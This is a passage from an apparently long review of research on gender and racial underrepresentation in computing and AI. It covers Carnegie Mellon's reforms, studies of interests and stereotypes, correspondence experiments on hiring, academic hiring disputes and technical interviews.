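In *Ambient Belonging*, Cheryan, Plaut, Davies and colleagues (2009) tested whether the geek image drives women away from computer science. Interviews cannot settle this, because women who are leaving anyway may cite the image as a reason. The researchers asked students who were not studying computer science to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. The room contained a Star Trek poster, comics, video game boxes, junk food and computer parts for some students, and a nature poster, water bottles and general-interest magazines for others. Women reported less interest in computer science than men did in the first room, but not in the second. In later experiments, students chose between teams or employers that they knew only by the objects in their rooms. Women preferred the one without the geek objects, even when both teams consisted entirely of women.

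Because the researchers controlled the furnishings, they could attribute the difference to the objects. However, they measured students' interest only a few minutes after the students saw the room, not which degree they went on to choose. The experiments were also small, with a little over 250 students across all four. The finding is also relevant to workplaces, since companies furnish offices too.

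None of this explains why women feel less at home in computing than in medicine, which is also hard to get into and was also once a man's profession. Leslie, Cimpian, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Expectations of Brilliance Underlie Gender Distributions Across Academic Disciplines*, proposed that the difference lies in what a field's members think it takes to succeed. They asked 1,820 academics in 30 subjects how far success in their subject depends on a gift that can't be taught. Women earned a smaller share of doctorates in the subjects whose academics believed most strongly in such a gift (a correlation of about −0.6). The same was true of Black students but not of Asian Americans, which fits the idea that the belief deters groups stereotyped as less gifted. In a follow-up study that West and colleagues cite, computer science scored relatively high on this scale among scientific and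 technical fields.

Ginther and Kahn replied in *Science* that the belief that a subject requires genius made no difference once they allowed for how mathematical each subject was. Cimpian and Leslie answered that the measures in that analysis overlapped too heavily for anyone to separate their effects, and that the belief still mattered in analyses without this problem. The dispute is hard to settle with data on 30 subjects. The correlation also does not show how the belief would operate. Women may avoid subjects that they think require genius, or professors who think genius is necessary may fail to see it in women, which would be discrimination.

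### What Carnegie Mellon changed

Carnegie Mellon started changing its programme while the interviews were still going on. The best-known change came in 1999. According to Frieze and Quesenberry's *How Computer Science at CMU Is Attracting and Retaining Women*, in Communications of the ACM, the university stopped requiring applicants to have programming experience and began to look for leadership potential, while still demanding high test scores, particularly in mathematics and science.

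Beginners also needed courses they could pass. The school let novices and experienced programmers start in different first-year courses, reach the same level and still graduate on time. It trained its teaching assistants and added courses that applied computing to other disciplines and to the work of local charities. Lenore Blum, a longtime advocate for women in mathematics, joined the staff and set up Women@SCS, a committee of students with direct access to the dean. The committee ran peer tutoring for a course that novices found especially hard.

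| Group | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants, 1995 | 7 of 95 | 7% |
| Entrants, 2000 | 54 of 130 | 42% |
| Entrants, 2008 | – | 21% |
| Entrants, 2014 | 56 of 138 | 41% |
| Entrants, 2018 | 105 of 211 | 50% |
| All undergraduates, spring 2024 | 436 of 993 | 44% |
| All undergraduates, spring 2025 | 395 of 1,007 | 39% |

The first two rows come from Fisher and Margolis, the next two from Carnegie Mellon University's *Class of 2018*, and the 2018 figure from Frieze and Quesenberry. The last two rows are sums of figures in Carnegie Mellon University's *Enrollment by Degree Level, Legal Sex, and Race/Citizenship* (2025). These two rows cover every undergraduate in the School of Computer Science, including those taking its degree in AI, so they are not strictly comparable with the other rows.

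West and colleagues write that the admissions change "alone" raised women's enrolment dramatically. The people who worked on the case list more causes. The school made the changes within a few years of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The admissions office may also have done more than drop a requirement. Fisher and Margolis mention a "recent divergence in admission rates between men and women" and ask for careful scrutiny of the results. They do not say which way the rates diverged, but because women's share was rising quickly, the office was probably accepting a larger fraction of female applicants than of male applicants.

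The gains did not last on their own. Women's share of entrants had halved by 2008, nine years after Carnegie Mellon dropped its programming requirement, and then recovered. In 2016 women earned 21% of the university's computer science degrees, according to a feature on the website of Computing at School, a British network of computing teachers. Blum explained there that men transfer into the subject more often than women, which lowers women's share in the later years. Frieze and Quesenberry report that men and women now graduate at the same rate.

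Women's share of the school's undergraduates fell again between spring 2024 and spring 2025, when there were 41 fewer women but 14 more undergraduates overall. This may be part of a wider decline, since the number of women taking computer science degrees fell by 6% in the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey. Women's share of undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon is still well above the 24.4% in that survey. Women make up a smaller share of the school's postgraduates, at 33% of master's students and 32% of doctoral students.

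Carnegie Mellon has done less well on race. Excluding international students and those of unreported race, 6.2% of its computing undergraduates in spring 2025 were Black and 11.8% were Hispanic, compared with 8.6% and 16.5% at the departments in the association's survey. Its 395 women included 11 Black and 16 Hispanic women. West and colleagues warned that programmes for "women in tech" tend to favour white women. At Carnegie Mellon, Asian women are the largest group, numbering 192 compared with 46 white women, but the warning that gains for women may not reach Black and Hispanic women still applies.

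This case supports both explanations. Supporters of the pipeline explanation can argue that women's share rose sixfold before any employer was involved, so the supply was short and a university could increase it. Supporters of the workplace explanation can argue that the university changed its own conduct, by dropping an entry requirement that did not predict success and by making the place friendlier. An employer could similarly drop a needless doctorate requirement. The case is evidence that institutions, in this instance a university, can create the shortage.

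Carnegie Mellon's increase in women is weaker evidence about the national supply. A selective university that attracts more women may be taking them from other computing departments, just as one friendly company can take them from another. Some of Carnegie Mellon's new women had never programmed and might not have studied computing anywhere else, but nobody has counted them. Women earned only 17.9% of the American computer science degrees in the association's 2016 survey, the year they made up 48% of Carnegie Mellon's entrants. Harvey Mudd College in California raised women's share of its computer science students from 10% to 40% in six years, so the result can be repeated. Blum says in *Toward a Level Playing Field in Computer Science* that other universities could adapt everything Carnegie Mellon did. Frieze and Quesenberry are more cautious, because state universities face legal constraints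 that a private one may not.

### Teams and summer jobs

Fisher and Margolis concluded that more women than men cared about what computing is for, and they recommended teaching it in context. Commisso writes on the university's website that some schools then changed their courses to suit these supposed differences between the sexes. Blum and Frieze, who later repeated the interviews at Carnegie Mellon, thought this was a mistake. In an article for the Computing Research Association, they argued that the earlier study had found strong differences because the programme had so few women. Once the classes were more balanced, they found men and women much more alike. This does not quite prove their point, because the new admissions policy had also brought in men with broader interests, and the similarity may be due as much to who was admitted as to a change in culture.

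Engineering schools moved towards team projects partly because they believed teamwork would suit women. Seron, Silbey and colleagues (2016), in *Persistence Is Cultural*, found that teamwork was one of the settings where women began to doubt that they belonged. They paid about 40 engineering students $100 a month to write diary entries twice a month for four years, more than 3,000 in total. The students attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Olin College, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Smith College, which admits only women. The researchers also interviewed 100 students in their first and fourth years.

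The students could write about anything in their diaries, except on three occasions when the researchers set a topic. One topic was a controversy over the Harvard president's remarks about women in science, which gave the students one hint of what the researchers cared about.

Women and men entered engineering with similar records in mathematics and science, and did equally well in their formal courses. Their experiences diverged when they worked with other people. One diarist described two women who had spent hours building a robot for a design class. The men in their group arrived, gave them menial tasks and went off to the machine shop. Another student saw no problem, since women were in charge of four of the five final projects that semester. Seron and colleagues note that those women were managing the projects while others did the building. This interpretation is debatable, because the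 student felt empowered and leading a team is not obviously a lesser job.

Internships widened the difference. Almost all the men described them as a good experience, and often as a high point of their education. Several women also loved the work, but others described supervisors who ignored them or work so dull that they questioned their career choice. One wrote that female interns at a defence contractor shuffled papers while men with less experience got real engineering assignments.

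Seron and colleagues describe patterns with words like "many" and "typical" instead of counts, and they do not show that the women who wrote about sexism were the ones who left engineering. Their earlier survey of 700 students at the same four schools also found no significant difference in persistence between schools. If sexist classmates were the main problem, women at Smith, a women's college, should have been more likely to stay. Smith students may have left at similar rates because they spent their summers in the same companies as everyone else, in which case internships would matter more than classmates.

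### Average differences in interests

Some psychologists think that women would choose computing less often than men even if everyone made them welcome. *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) combined the results of interest questionnaires from about half a million people. On average, men preferred working with things and women preferred working with people. The gap was 0.93 standard deviations, which means that a man picked at random would be more interested in things than a woman picked at random about three times in four.

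*All STEM Fields Are Not Created Equal* (Su and Rounds, 2015) found that the gender gap in interests was largest in engineering and reversed in the social sciences and medical services, and that women's share of each field followed the same pattern. The level of mathematical ability a field required did not account for this pattern. This is the greatest strength of the interests argument, because anyone who blames bad treatment has to explain why women became so numerous in medicine and biology, where bad treatment also occurs, but not in computing.

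The argument predicts actual numbers less well. Suppose interest in things follows a bell curve for each sex, with the gap that Su and colleagues found, and people study computing if their interest exceeds some threshold. Women's share of computing students then depends heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold for studying computing | Men above it | Women above it | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
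| Interest of the average woman | 82% | 50% | 38% |
| Interest of the average man | 50% | 18% | 26% |
| One standard deviation above the average man | 16% | 3% | 14% |

The first row is close to women's share of American computer science majors in 1984, which was 37%. The middle row is close to today's share of degrees; in 2015 it was 18%. If the gap in interests stayed fixed, the threshold would have had to rise from a level that four in five men exceed to one that about one in four men exceed. A more likely explanation is that people's idea of computing changed. If so, interest in things only partly explains the decline, because the subject's image determines whether someone who likes people, or wants to do some good, can see a place in it.

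Questionnaires also record interests after years of schooling and advice. Students who left computer science at Carnegie Mellon would have scored as uninterested in computing, although Fisher and Margolis found that many of them had started out interested.

James Damore, a software engineer at Google, made the interests argument famous with an internal memo in the summer of 2017. He argued that men and women differ on average in their preferences and abilities, partly for biological reasons, and that this may explain some of the shortage of women in technology and in senior jobs. He therefore considered Google's diversity programmes, some of which were open only to certain groups, unfair. He accepted that the sexes overlap a great deal and that nobody can judge an individual from an average. He also suggested making engineering more collaborative and part-time work more acceptable. Google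 fired him that August, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said parts of the memo advanced harmful gender stereotypes.

Serious research supports the claim about interests in Damore's memo. His biological claim needs different evidence, because a questionnaire can measure the size of a gap without showing its cause. His argument also applies much better to who becomes an engineer than to what happens afterwards. Women who are engineers at Google chose the work and passed the interviews, so the average interests of women in general do little to explain why one of them leaves or misses a promotion.

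### Equal countries and Malaysia

*The Gender-Equality Paradox in STEM Education* (Stoet and Geary, 2018) reported that women were less well represented among STEM graduates in countries that scored higher on an index of gender equality. One might expect the opposite if discrimination keeps women out of science and technology. The study used test scores from about 472,000 teenagers in 67 countries and regions, along with figures on graduates. Girls did as well as or better than boys at science in most places. Stoet and Geary suggested that women in poorer and less equal countries choose technical subjects for economic security, while women in richer ones are freer to study what they like.

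Richardson, Reiches, Bruch and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce the result from the published description. Readers had supposed that Stoet and Geary used women's share of STEM graduates, but they had used a ratio of the two sexes' tendencies to study STEM. If 60% of a country's graduates are women, and 20% of the women and 30% of the men graduate in STEM, then women are half of the STEM graduates, since 60 × 0.2 and 40 × 0.3 are both 12. Stoet and Geary's measure gives 20 ÷ (20 + 30), or 40%. Their measure is defensible because it stops a surplus of women at university from hiding women's preferences. But Richardson and colleagues found that the relationship was weaker when they used women's share of STEM graduates, and that it depended on which equality index they used. Stoet and Geary corrected the description of their method and stood by their conclusion.

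Even a solid correlation across countries would not show the cause, since gender-equal countries also tend to be rich and differ in how early pupils choose their subjects. It would also describe STEM as a whole, not AI specifically.

Women are about half of Malaysia's computer science students in higher education, according to research by Vivian Lagesen that West and colleagues summarise. Malaysian students see computing as a suitable career for women because it is indoor office work. Frieze and Quesenberry add that researchers in Mauritius also found no shortage of women in computing. They also cite Galpin, who compared more than 30 countries and concluded that women's reasons for studying computing vary by country.

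The Malaysian case rules out the idea that women everywhere lack the ability or inclination to study computing. Average differences in interests remain possible, and the case even fits Stoet and Geary's suggestion that women choose technical subjects for security where security is scarce. Malaysian students also hold a stereotype about what sort of work suits a woman, but theirs favours computing. Since American students could in principle come to see a desk job as suitable for women too, the comparison suggests that a good deal of the American shortage comes from the field's image. The comparison provides no evidence on how Malaysian employers treat the graduates.

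### Changing who applies

*More Women in Tech?* (Del Carpio and Guadalupe, 2022) isolated the effect of an image better than comparisons between countries can, since countries differ in too many other ways. This field experiment randomly varied the recruitment message for a five-month coding programme for women from low-income backgrounds in Peru. Some women received only the ordinary information about the programme. Others also read that women can succeed in technology, and their message included a successful woman as a role model, information about the rewards of the work and the promise of a network of other women. The application rate was 7% in the first group and 15% in the second.

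Del Carpio and Guadalupe also compared who applied after seeing each message. They concluded that some women with high cognitive scores had been staying away because working in technology clashed with their idea of what women do. The longer message led some of them to apply.

The experiment is strong evidence that women's stated lack of interest can change quickly and cheaply. It does not show that identity was the only barrier, since some women may have applied because they learned that programmers earn good money. Only women could join the programme, so the experiment does not measure how much of the gap between men and women such a message would close. Applying for a short course is also a smaller commitment than choosing a degree or a career.

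### Where the fault lies

West and colleagues' charge that pipeline research blames women's psychology fairly describes the interests argument, which explains the shortage by what women on average want. It partly describes Fisher and Margolis, who considered teaching women students some cognitive psychology to protect their confidence. But most of their recommendations were for the department, which they told to admit inexperienced students, rethink its courses and stop using early classes to weed people out. The charge applies less to the other studies. Varma's students complained about classmates and teachers, Cheryan and colleagues changed the furniture without trying to change the women, and Leslie and colleagues questioned professors about their subjects. Seron and colleagues go furthest, asking engineering schools to move away from "psychological or individualistic explanations of women's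 confidence."

The charge seems to confuse where researchers measure a problem with where they place its cause. They can measure a woman's falling confidence and still attribute it to the people around her.

West and colleagues make a stronger case when they object to how companies use the research. They cite a survey of founders of venture-backed companies in which men were more than twice as likely as women to blame the pipeline for the industry's lack of diversity. They also cite a survey that found 32 leading technology companies spent only 5% of their 2017 charitable giving on correcting the gender imbalance and less than 0.1% on removing barriers for women of colour. Companies that believed the pipeline explanation would presumably spend more on fixing the pipeline.

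Seron's study is about education, but its diaries are also evidence for the workplace explanation because the interns who wrote them had met employers. Most students in the other studies had not. The research therefore doesn't show what happens when graduates apply for jobs, since students who have never applied can't know how employers compare women with men. It also doesn't show the effect of the industry's reputation, because students put off by it look the same as students who simply preferred another subject.

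The research also concerns computing or engineering in general, rarely AI, and it covers race much less than gender. Even Seron and colleagues, who recruited extra students from ethnic minorities, analysed only gender because they still had so few of those students.

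## Observation and experiments in hiring

Some researchers have studied employers directly by taking notes at recruiting events, and others by sending out fictitious job applications.

### Recruiting sessions on one campus

In 2012 and 2013, the Stanford sociologists Alison Wynn and Shelley Correll studied the information sessions that technology companies hold at universities to recruit students who are about to graduate. Their observers attended 84 sessions at one elite West Coast university, where 66 companies were recruiting mainly entry-level engineers (Schoenberger, 2018). The women who attended had already come most of the way through the pipeline, so schools were not responsible for anything in the sessions that discouraged them.

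Poets&Quants' *How Tech Companies ‘Alienate’ Women In Recruiting* reports that the observers were Wynn and three other women, all graduate students young enough to pass for undergraduates looking for work. They noted who presented, what the company's women did, how the presenters talked and whether women in the audience asked questions. They looked for things that earlier research had linked to women's discomfort, including the geek culture that had put women off in Cheryan and colleagues' experiments.

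The counts below come from Poets&Quants and from HR Dive.

| What the observers recorded | Share |
|---|---|
| Women among the people attending, on average | 24% |
| Sessions with mainly male presenters | 84% |
| Sessions with no woman presenting | 24% |
| Sessions where the company's women had marginal roles | 58% |
| Sessions where a woman engineer presented core technical content | 22% |
| Sessions with references to geek culture | 40% |

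Poets&Quants also reports that a woman presented technical content in 14 of the 84 sessions, which is 17%, not 22%. The count of 14 and the 22% would both be right if the percentage covered only the 64 or so sessions in which any woman presented.

The marginal roles included setting up food and handing out T-shirts. At one start-up's session, three male engineers asked students to pass their raffle tickets to the "lovely ladies", who were the company's recruiters. A few presenters joked about pornography and prostitution. Correll told Schoenberger that much of the worst material came from presenters who were improvising and trying to be funny. Large companies did somewhat better than small ones. Videos, which someone had usually checked beforehand, did better than live talks.

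About half the sessions also had something that Wynn and Correll expected to attract women, such as a plain explanation of the work or its effect on the world. Women asked questions at 65% of those sessions and at 36% of the others. The difference is suggestive, but the companies chose how to present themselves, and those that explained their work plainly may also have drawn more women, making it more likely that at least one would ask a question.

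The study's larger gap is that Wynn and Correll did not follow the students to see who applied, so they recorded conditions that could plausibly drive women away but not how many women those conditions deterred. They also had no sessions by banks or hospitals for comparison, so the study cannot show that technology companies are worse than employers that recruit more women. They wrote, cautiously, that company representatives "may" puncture the pipeline.

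### How a correspondence experiment works

Losses are easier to measure one step later, when an employer decides whom to contact. Correspondence experiments measure them by sending employers matched fictitious applications. Researchers assign a name to each résumé at random, so the same qualifications sometimes go out as Emily's and sometimes as Greg's, and they give the applicants working telephone numbers and email addresses. The employers don't know they are taking part. Because the names are random, a large enough difference in replies can be attributed to the name.

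Hiring experiments need many applications to detect small differences in how often employers reply to men and women. If employers reply to 12% of men and 10% of women, researchers would need about 3,800 applications from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is why most experiments can measure differences across a labour market but not at a particular company, and why small experiments often have conflicting results.

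The method's design also limits what it can measure. It stops at the first reply, before any interview, offer or salary, and covers only advertised jobs. A gap in replies is not the same as a gap in employment, because a person ignored by one employer can apply to another. The economist James Heckman made a similar point in 1998, arguing that the experiments measure how the average advertiser behaves, while real applicants seek out employers who will hire them.

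### Replies to women and men

For *The mark of a woman's record*, Quadlin (2018) sent 2,106 job applications to American employers, varying the applicants' gender, grades and university subject. Women and men heard back about equally often overall, according to Ohio State News. Among applicants with top grades, however, men got nearly twice as many calls as women. Grades hardly affected how often employers called men, but employers called women with top grades less often than women with moderate ones. Among mathematics graduates with top grades, employers called 25% of the men and 8% of the women, Fortune (2018) reports. Quadlin found no such gap for graduates in English or business.

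Quadlin then surveyed 261 hiring managers and concluded that employers want competence and commitment from men but likeability from women, and suspect that very able women are not likeable. The result may not carry over to AI companies, though it would be alarming if it did, since they say they want people with excellent marks in mathematics. The vacancies were entry-level jobs open to graduates of any subject, and the managers were not choosing programmers. The mathematics figures also come from a small part of the sample. If Quadlin divided the applications evenly, about 700 came from mathematics graduates, and only some of those had top grades.

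For *Gender discrimination in hiring* (2021), Ahmed, Granberg and Khanna sent more than 3,200 applications for jobs in 15 occupations in Sweden. Employers replied positively to women almost five percentage points more often than to men. The whole difference came from female-dominated occupations, where men were about half as likely as women to get a positive reply. There was no significant difference in male-dominated occupations.

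Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, reach different conclusions about bias in hiring for male-dominated jobs, the kind most relevant to AI. Galos and Coppock (2023) reanalysed more than 70 experiments from 26 countries. *Gender equity in hiring*, an article on a recruitment algorithm, summarises their result as showing that being a woman can be a disadvantage in male-dominated jobs, which tend to pay better, and is an advantage in female-dominated ones. Schaerer and colleagues (2023) pooled 85 experiments with more than 360,000 applications, sent between 1976 and 2020. They found that employers used to favour men for male-dominated and mixed jobs, but that this preference had disappeared by about 2009 and, if anything, reversed slightly. Employers' preference for women in female-dominated jobs had not changed. Schaerer and colleagues also asked scientists and members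 of the public to guess the results, and both groups overestimated the bias against women.

Dates may explain part of the disagreement, since an average over several decades can show a bias that employers have since dropped. In any case, the recent averages are too small to explain the shortage of women in technical AI jobs. The earlier comparison with computer science degrees put women's hiring rate as members of technical staff at about 65% of men's, and Schaerer and colleagues' figures for recent years show no gap close to that size. Averages can mislead, though, as the largest American experiment on race shows.

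### Replies to Black and Hispanic applicants

Experiments on race have produced much more consistent results. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with names common among white people, such as Emily and Greg, got a call 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with names common among Black people, such as Lakisha and Jamal. The gap was about the same for women's and men's names. If employers decide independently, ten applications at those rates would give a white applicant a 64% chance of at least one call and a Black applicant a 49% chance.

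Quillian and colleagues (2017) pooled the American field experiments since 1989. White applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap between white and Black applicants had not narrowed in 25 years. The sharp contrast with Schaerer's result on women is a reason not to treat "women and minorities" as one group with one problem.

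For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies to find out which ones discriminate. Each company received about 770, enough to draw some conclusions about individual employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, or roughly a tenth. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost.

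Kline and colleagues found that companies differed more in how they treated gender than in how they treated race. There was no significant average gap between women and men, because some companies clearly favoured men, others clearly favoured women, and the two cancelled out. These preferences don't cancel out for an individual applicant, since a woman who wants to be an engineer is not helped by a clothes shop that prefers women.

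It is uncertain how much of this applies to technology. Kline and colleagues applied for entry-level jobs that did not require a degree, and Bertrand and Mullainathan mostly for sales and clerical work. Names such as Lakisha may suggest a poor family as well as a Black one. Gaddis (2015) sent applications from graduates and found that a Black applicant with a degree from an elite university got about as many replies as a white applicant with a degree from a less selective one. Banerjee and colleagues (2009), who studied caste in Delhi, found discrimination against some lower castes in call centres but none in software jobs. They suspected that software skills are easier to verify, so employers infer less from a name. Experiments in shops and offices cannot show whether the same is true for race in American software companies.

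### Professors choosing between candidates

The most heated argument about gender in hiring has been over universities, which employ many AI researchers and train most of the others. In experiments there, researchers ask professors to assess a candidate, and vary the candidate's gender. The professors know they are being studied, though not what the study is about, whereas employers who are sent test applications don't know about the test.

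Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012), in *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, sent 127 professors of biology, chemistry and physics the same application for a laboratory manager job. The applicant was named "John" in about half the copies and "Jennifer" in the rest. The professors believed that their comments would go to a real student. On a seven-point scale, they rated John's competence at about 4.0 and Jennifer's at about 3.3. They also offered Jennifer less mentoring and an average salary of $26,508, 12% less than John's $30,238. Women professors were as biased as men. The professors liked Jennifer more than John, which fits Moss-Racusin and colleagues' view that the cause was a stereotype about competence and not hostility.

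This became one of the most cited studies in psychology, but it has not held up well. In *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, Nathan Honeycutt, Neil Lewis and two colleagues repeated it about ten years later. They used the same application and registered their methods in advance, and the journal accepted the work before anyone knew the results. Lee Jussim, one of the four, describes the study in Unsafe Science's *REVERSAL*. Across three experiments with about 1,100 professors at 55 universities, including professors of technology and engineering, the professors rated Jennifer above John. This bias was smaller than the one the original study found in John's favor. The four had disagreed beforehand about what would happen, and two had expected the original result to hold up, though more weakly.

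The replication deserves more weight because it was much larger, but it does not quite prove that the first result was a fluke. Attitudes may have changed in a decade, partly because of the original study, and some professors may have recognised a test they had read about. If they did recognise it, the replication is still good evidence about what professors do now when they are thinking about gender, but weaker evidence about what they do when they are not.

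Experiments on hiring for permanent academic jobs had already found a preference for women. Williams and Ceci (2015) asked about 870 American professors in four fields to choose among candidates for an assistant professorship. The professors preferred a woman to an identically qualified man by two to one, except for male economists, who had no preference. In a follow-up, *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring*, the woman was slightly weaker than her male rivals, and the preference disappeared. The professors seem to have used gender only to break ties.

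Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, list seven published experiments of this kind on professorships. Six found a preference for women, and the exception, from 1999, was the oldest and smallest. Professors who know they are in a study might give the answer that looks good, so Ceci and Williams also cite records of real appointments.

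The best of these records come from a National Research Council survey of 89 American research universities. The first three columns below show the survey's figures, as Ceci and Williams report them. The other three are calculated from those figures, using the same method as the earlier comparison of hires with degrees.

| Field | Women among new PhDs | Women among applicants | Women among job offers | Women's rate of applying, as a share of men's | Women's rate of offers per application, as a share of men's | Women's rate of offers per PhD, as a share of men's |
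|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 45% | 26% | 34% | 43% | 147% | 63% |
| Chemistry | 32% | 18% | 29% | 47% | 186% | 87% |

Female applicants did better than male applicants. But so few women applied that a woman with a biology doctorate was still much less likely than a man with one to be offered a professorship. Ceci and Williams are right that these universities did not favour men among their applicants, but the universities still lost many qualified women.

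The records from computer science are harder to interpret. In a study published in 2003, women with doctorates applied for six academic jobs on average and men for 25. Women received 0.55 offers per application and men 0.19. The women's rate was almost three times the men's, but this may not show that employers preferred women, because someone who applies for only six jobs probably picks the six that suit her best. Multiplying the averages gives about 3.3 offers per woman and 4.8 per man.

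Ceci and Williams give most weight to children in explaining why women apply less. Among research fellows at the University of California who had a child after starting the post, 41% of the women and 20% of the men gave up on becoming research professors. Among those who had no children and wanted none, women and men gave up at about the same rate.

### The adversarial collaboration and its critics

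Critics could dismiss Williams and Ceci's results because the two had argued the same side for years. The economist Shulamit Kahn joined them in a five-year adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who have published opposing findings agree to write a paper they can all accept (Conversable Economist, 2023).

Kahn, Ceci and Williams (2023), in *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*, reviewed research from 2000 to 2020 on people in or applying for permanent academic posts. They found that women did as well as men in American grant funding, paper acceptances and letters of recommendation, and better than men in hiring. They found bias against women in teaching ratings and pay. The pay gap was 3.6% after adjusting for rank, field and other factors, compared with the 18% that salary surveys usually report.

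PsyPost points out that the study covers only permanent posts, which leaves out a large part of the academic workforce, where bias might take other forms. A related worry is that the data omit people who drop out before applying for a permanent post. According to Ceci and Williams, two philosophers demanded that a journal retract work of this kind because denying gender bias resembles denying climate change. That comparison is a reason to care whether the findings are true, but it isn't evidence against them.

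Garr-Schultz and colleagues made the most interesting reply, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Has Academia Become More Gender-Fair for Women?* discusses. They wrote about "masculine defaults", qualities or habits, such as self-promotion, that people associate with men and that a profession treats as its normal standard. Ceci and Williams answer that a rule rewarding self-promotion applies equally to men and women who promote themselves, so evaluators are not biased. Garr-Schultz and colleagues could accept this and still object to the standard itself. If good science doesn't require self-promotion, a university that rewards it will lose able women even if it treats equal candidates alike.

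The two sides mostly agree about the data here, but they disagree about whether "bias" should cover only the comparison of candidates or also the choice of criteria.

In one field experiment, professors in nearly every subject answered emails from prospective doctoral students more often when the students had white men's names. According to *The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline*, a thirty-year analysis of degrees, the size of this bias in a field did not predict how many women worked there, and the bias against white women was stronger in health subjects than in computer science. Bias among professors can therefore harm women in computing without explaining why computing has fewer women than medicine.

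### Who gets considered in technology

Technology companies fill many jobs in ways that correspondence experiments don't test, such as through employee referrals. Referrals tend to reproduce the makeup of the existing staff. Suppose a company hires only through referrals, a fifth of the people men recommend are women, and half of the people women recommend are women. If everyone recommends equally often, women's share of the staff will settle at 29%, even if half of the qualified people in the city are women, because the result depends only on whom employees recommend.

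Beaman and colleagues (2018) tested whether men overlook qualified women by running a recruitment drive for a firm in Malawi, in which applicants could recommend someone they knew. Men with a free choice recommended few women, even when they were paid more for recommending someone good. Yet they could find qualified women when the researchers asked them to. Malawi's job market differs from Silicon Valley's, but an American survey by the salary-data company PayScale points the same way. White women were 12% less likely than comparable white men to say that they had got a referral, men of colour 26% less likely and women of colour 35% less likely. These figures depend on people's memories and on how well PayScale matched comparable workers.

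Where companies recruit has a similar effect. Sixty-six companies came to the one elite university that Wynn and Correll studied. April Curley, who recruited for Google at historically Black universities, has accused the company of rejecting good candidates from those schools. A company that visits only research universities misses many Black graduates, because Black students earn a smaller share of computing degrees there than of STEM degrees nationally.

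The wording of a job advertisement can also reduce the pool of applicants. According to *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation*, experiments have found that explicitly gendered words put off qualified people of the other sex. Most large employers no longer use words like "salesman", though, and evidence on subtler words such as "competitive" is less consistent.

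Raviv Murciano-Goroff's *Missing Women in Tech* (2022) compares the skills programmers listed on a recruiting website with the code they had published. Among programmers who had used a given language, women were about 11% less likely than men to list it. Recruiters relied heavily on these lists and did not adjust for women's underreporting. They were also about 6% less likely to contact a woman than a man with comparable visible qualifications, even when she had a strong record of published code.

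The study separates the chances women lost because they claimed less from those they lost because recruiters preferred men. A head count would combine the two. A correspondence experiment could detect only the second loss, because the researchers write the résumés and give every applicant the same confidence. The result fits LinkedIn's finding that women's share of AI talent rises when it infers skills that people have not listed. The study's main limit is that programmers who publish their code may be unusual, and women who do so in a mostly male community may be even more unusual.

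### Solving problems while someone watches

Software companies commonly ask candidates to solve a programming problem at a whiteboard and explain their reasoning while an interviewer watches. In *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?*, Behroozi and colleagues (2020) tested how being watched affects performance. They gave 48 computer science students a typical interview problem. Half worked on it in the usual way, in front of an interviewer. The others worked at a whiteboard alone in a room and did not have to speak.

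In an experiment by Behroozi and colleagues, students who were watched by an interviewer did about half as well as those who worked alone, and showed more stress in both eye measurements and their own reports. Every woman in the watched group failed and every woman in the private group passed. People often repeat this result, but Behroozi and colleagues warned that they had too few women to draw a conclusion from it. The experiment shows that the usual interview partly measures how well people cope with an audience, but not that watching harms women more, since men also did worse when watched. Few programming jobs require coping with an audience, and a company that selects for it will reject some good programmers of both sexes.

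Men and women also respond differently to failure. In 2016 Aline Lerner, who runs a website where programmers practise technical interviews anonymously, used software to disguise people's voices so that some men sounded like women and some women like men. Interviewers' ratings did not change. Across the site, interviewers passed men more often than women, but women were about seven times as likely as men to leave after one or two bad interviews. When Lerner excluded people who had left early, the difference in pass rates disappeared. The experiment covered only 234 interviews, and the users had chosen to sign up, so a modest bias could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that companies may lose more women than men after an early rejection, even if the interviewer was fair.

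None of these experiments involved applications for AI research jobs. A correspondence experiment on such jobs would be hard to run because laboratories hire researchers partly on their publications, and an interviewer would quickly discover that an invented researcher has none. Companies have the information that would replace an experiment: who applied, who reached each stage and how each interviewer scored them.

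### What exclusionary hiring can mean

When West and colleagues list "exclusionary hiring" among the causes of the shortage, they use one phrase for practices that need quite different evidence.

| Practice | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between equal applicants by gender or race | Calling Greg but not Jamal | Correspondence experiments; experiments with matched CVs |
| Selecting on something the job does not need | Solving problems before an audience | Behroozi and colleagues, for programmers in general |
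| Looking for candidates in too few places | Referrals, visits to elite universities only | Beaman and colleagues, in Malawi |
| Putting off qualified people before they apply | Jokes at a recruiting session | Wynn and Correll, who did not measure the losses |

American law makes a similar distinction. An employer who treats two people differently because of their race or sex commits "disparate treatment". An employer whose neutral-looking rule shuts out one group without being necessary for the job may be liable for "disparate impact". The Supreme Court recognised this second kind of liability in 1971, in a case against a power company that required a high-school diploma for jobs that people without one were already doing well.

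Correspondence experiments can detect only the practice in the top row, because making the applicants equal removes everything the other practices act on. A company could pass such a test while finding all its engineers through its employees' friends. The recent null results for women are therefore good evidence against the version of the workplace explanation in which managers discard women's applications, but they don't test the other versions. For Black applicants, even this simplest version has strong support, at least in ordinary jobs.

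Supporters of the workplace explanation also have to consider that some AI jobs may really need the doctorate that employers ask for. An employer could test this by dropping the requirement for a random half of its vacancies and comparing how well the people hired for each half do the job.

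## Surveys of harassment and daily working life

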